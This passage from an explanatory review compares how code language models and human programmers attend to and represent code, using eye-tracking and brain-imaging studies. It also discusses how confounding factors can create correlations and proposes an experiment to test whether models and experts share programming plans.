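Kou and colleagues report a consistent mismatch between models and programmers, but how closely a given model matches depends heavily on the method. CodeParrot matched the programmers best on one measure and tied for last on another. It was also the worst of the six models at writing code, while GPT-4 was by far the best. Among these models, attending to the words that programmers consider essential was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the task.

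Eye tracking shows where people look in the code itself. In *EyeMulator*, a project that uses programmers' gaze to train code models, the 2025 paper reports that readers often jump between declarations, parameters and control flow. Such jumps would help someone collect the scattered lines of a plan, but also someone tracing the program's values. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, measured how closely people's gaze agrees, which gives a useful standard for judging models. They used three earlier experiments, in which programmers either described code or looked for bugs, and correlated the share of time that different people spent looking at each word:

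| Experiment | One person with the others | Trained model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code in a project | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Describing single Java methods | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Finding bugs in C | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Programmers agree only moderately with one another, so a low correlation between a model and one programmer doesn't show that the model processes code very differently from people. A model can predict programmers' behavior better than an individual programmer can because its predictions resemble the average programmer's, without one person's quirks.

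However, the model's scores don't show that code models naturally attend to the same words as people. Su and McMillan trained a small model with 350 million parameters to make its attention weights match the gaze data. They tested it on people whose gaze wasn't in the training data, but that data probably included other people's gaze on the same code. They also asked GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict which words a reader would look at next. When people were reading code, at most 5% of the words these models predicted were right, compared with 22% or 23% for the trained model. This tests how well the commercial models can predict human gaze, which may have little to do with their own attention.

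### Matches without shared plans

A correlation between a brain and a model can come entirely from a third factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rarity of a construct correlates 0.7 with a model's perplexity and 0.7 with a programmer's brain response. If the two have nothing else in common, they will still correlate 0.49 with each other, about as strongly as in the study of confusing code. A partial correlation removes the effect of a factor $Z$ from the correlation between $X$ and $Y$:

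$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Here the numerator is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7, so the partial correlation is 0. Researchers can control for length, difficulty or the number of steps in a run in the same way, but only for factors they have thought to measure.

A program's subject matter can have the same effect. In the 2022 study, half of the programs handled text and half handled numbers. A map that detected only this difference, and ranked programs randomly within each half, would always place the right program in the top half. On average, it would rank the right program above 75% of the others, compared with 50% by chance, without representing how any program works.

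A poor match is just as ambiguous, because people may recognise the same plan with different patterns of brain activity. Karas and colleagues listed the five brain regions that best matched each model layer for each student. For code, two students' lists overlapped by only 39% on average. Two experts could differ this much even if both recognised the same plan, such as a running total.

According to Srikant and colleagues, Ikutani and colleagues could tell from expert programmers' brain activity whether a piece of code did mathematics, searching, sorting or text processing. This is the brain study that comes closest to examining plans, but it did not include a model. Searching and sorting each cover several plans, so the categories are too broad to show that the experts recognised a particular one.

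### A comparison that would test for plans

None of these studies gave people and models matched plan-like and unplan-like programs. Such pairs would be a good start, but an unplan-like program is usually also harder and rarer. The experiment therefore needs a third kind of program, one that follows the usual plan but is equally hard for another reason, such as awkward arithmetic. For the averaging problem, the predictions would be:

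| Program | Signal for difficulty or rarity | Signal for a broken plan |
|---|---|---|
| Counter starts at 0 | weak | weak |
| Counter starts at 0, with awkward arithmetic | strong | weak |
| Counter starts at −1 to correct the loop | strong | strong |

The researchers would have to match the difficulty of the last two programs separately for people and for the model, since arithmetic that slows a person down may be easy for a model. The two programs would need to produce similar accuracy and reading times in people, and similar accuracy and perplexity in the model.

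Experts, novices and models would first do Soloway's gap-filling task, with the counter's starting value missing. Many code models can use the text on both sides of a gap, so the model would have the loop as context too. If experts and the model both rely on the plan, they should tend to write 0 in the third program and make fewer mistakes of this kind in the second. Comparing experts with novices would show whether the effect depends on experience, as it did in 1984, and researchers could make a similar comparison for models using versions saved early in training.

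In a second stage, experts would read the completed programs while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. The loop would appear first, so that readers would already know what starting value it needed when they reached the counter. The model would receive the text in the same order, and the researchers would probe it for a signal that separates the third program from the second. They could then test, across many plans and ways of breaking them, whether the programs that produce the largest brain responses also produce the strongest signals in the model, after controlling for perplexity, length and difficulty.

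In the last stage, which would be possible only in the model, the researchers would remove the signal from its hidden states and repeat the gap-filling task. If the signal carries the expectation that counters start at 0, the model should write 0 less often in the third program but handle the awkward arithmetic in the second program just as well as before.
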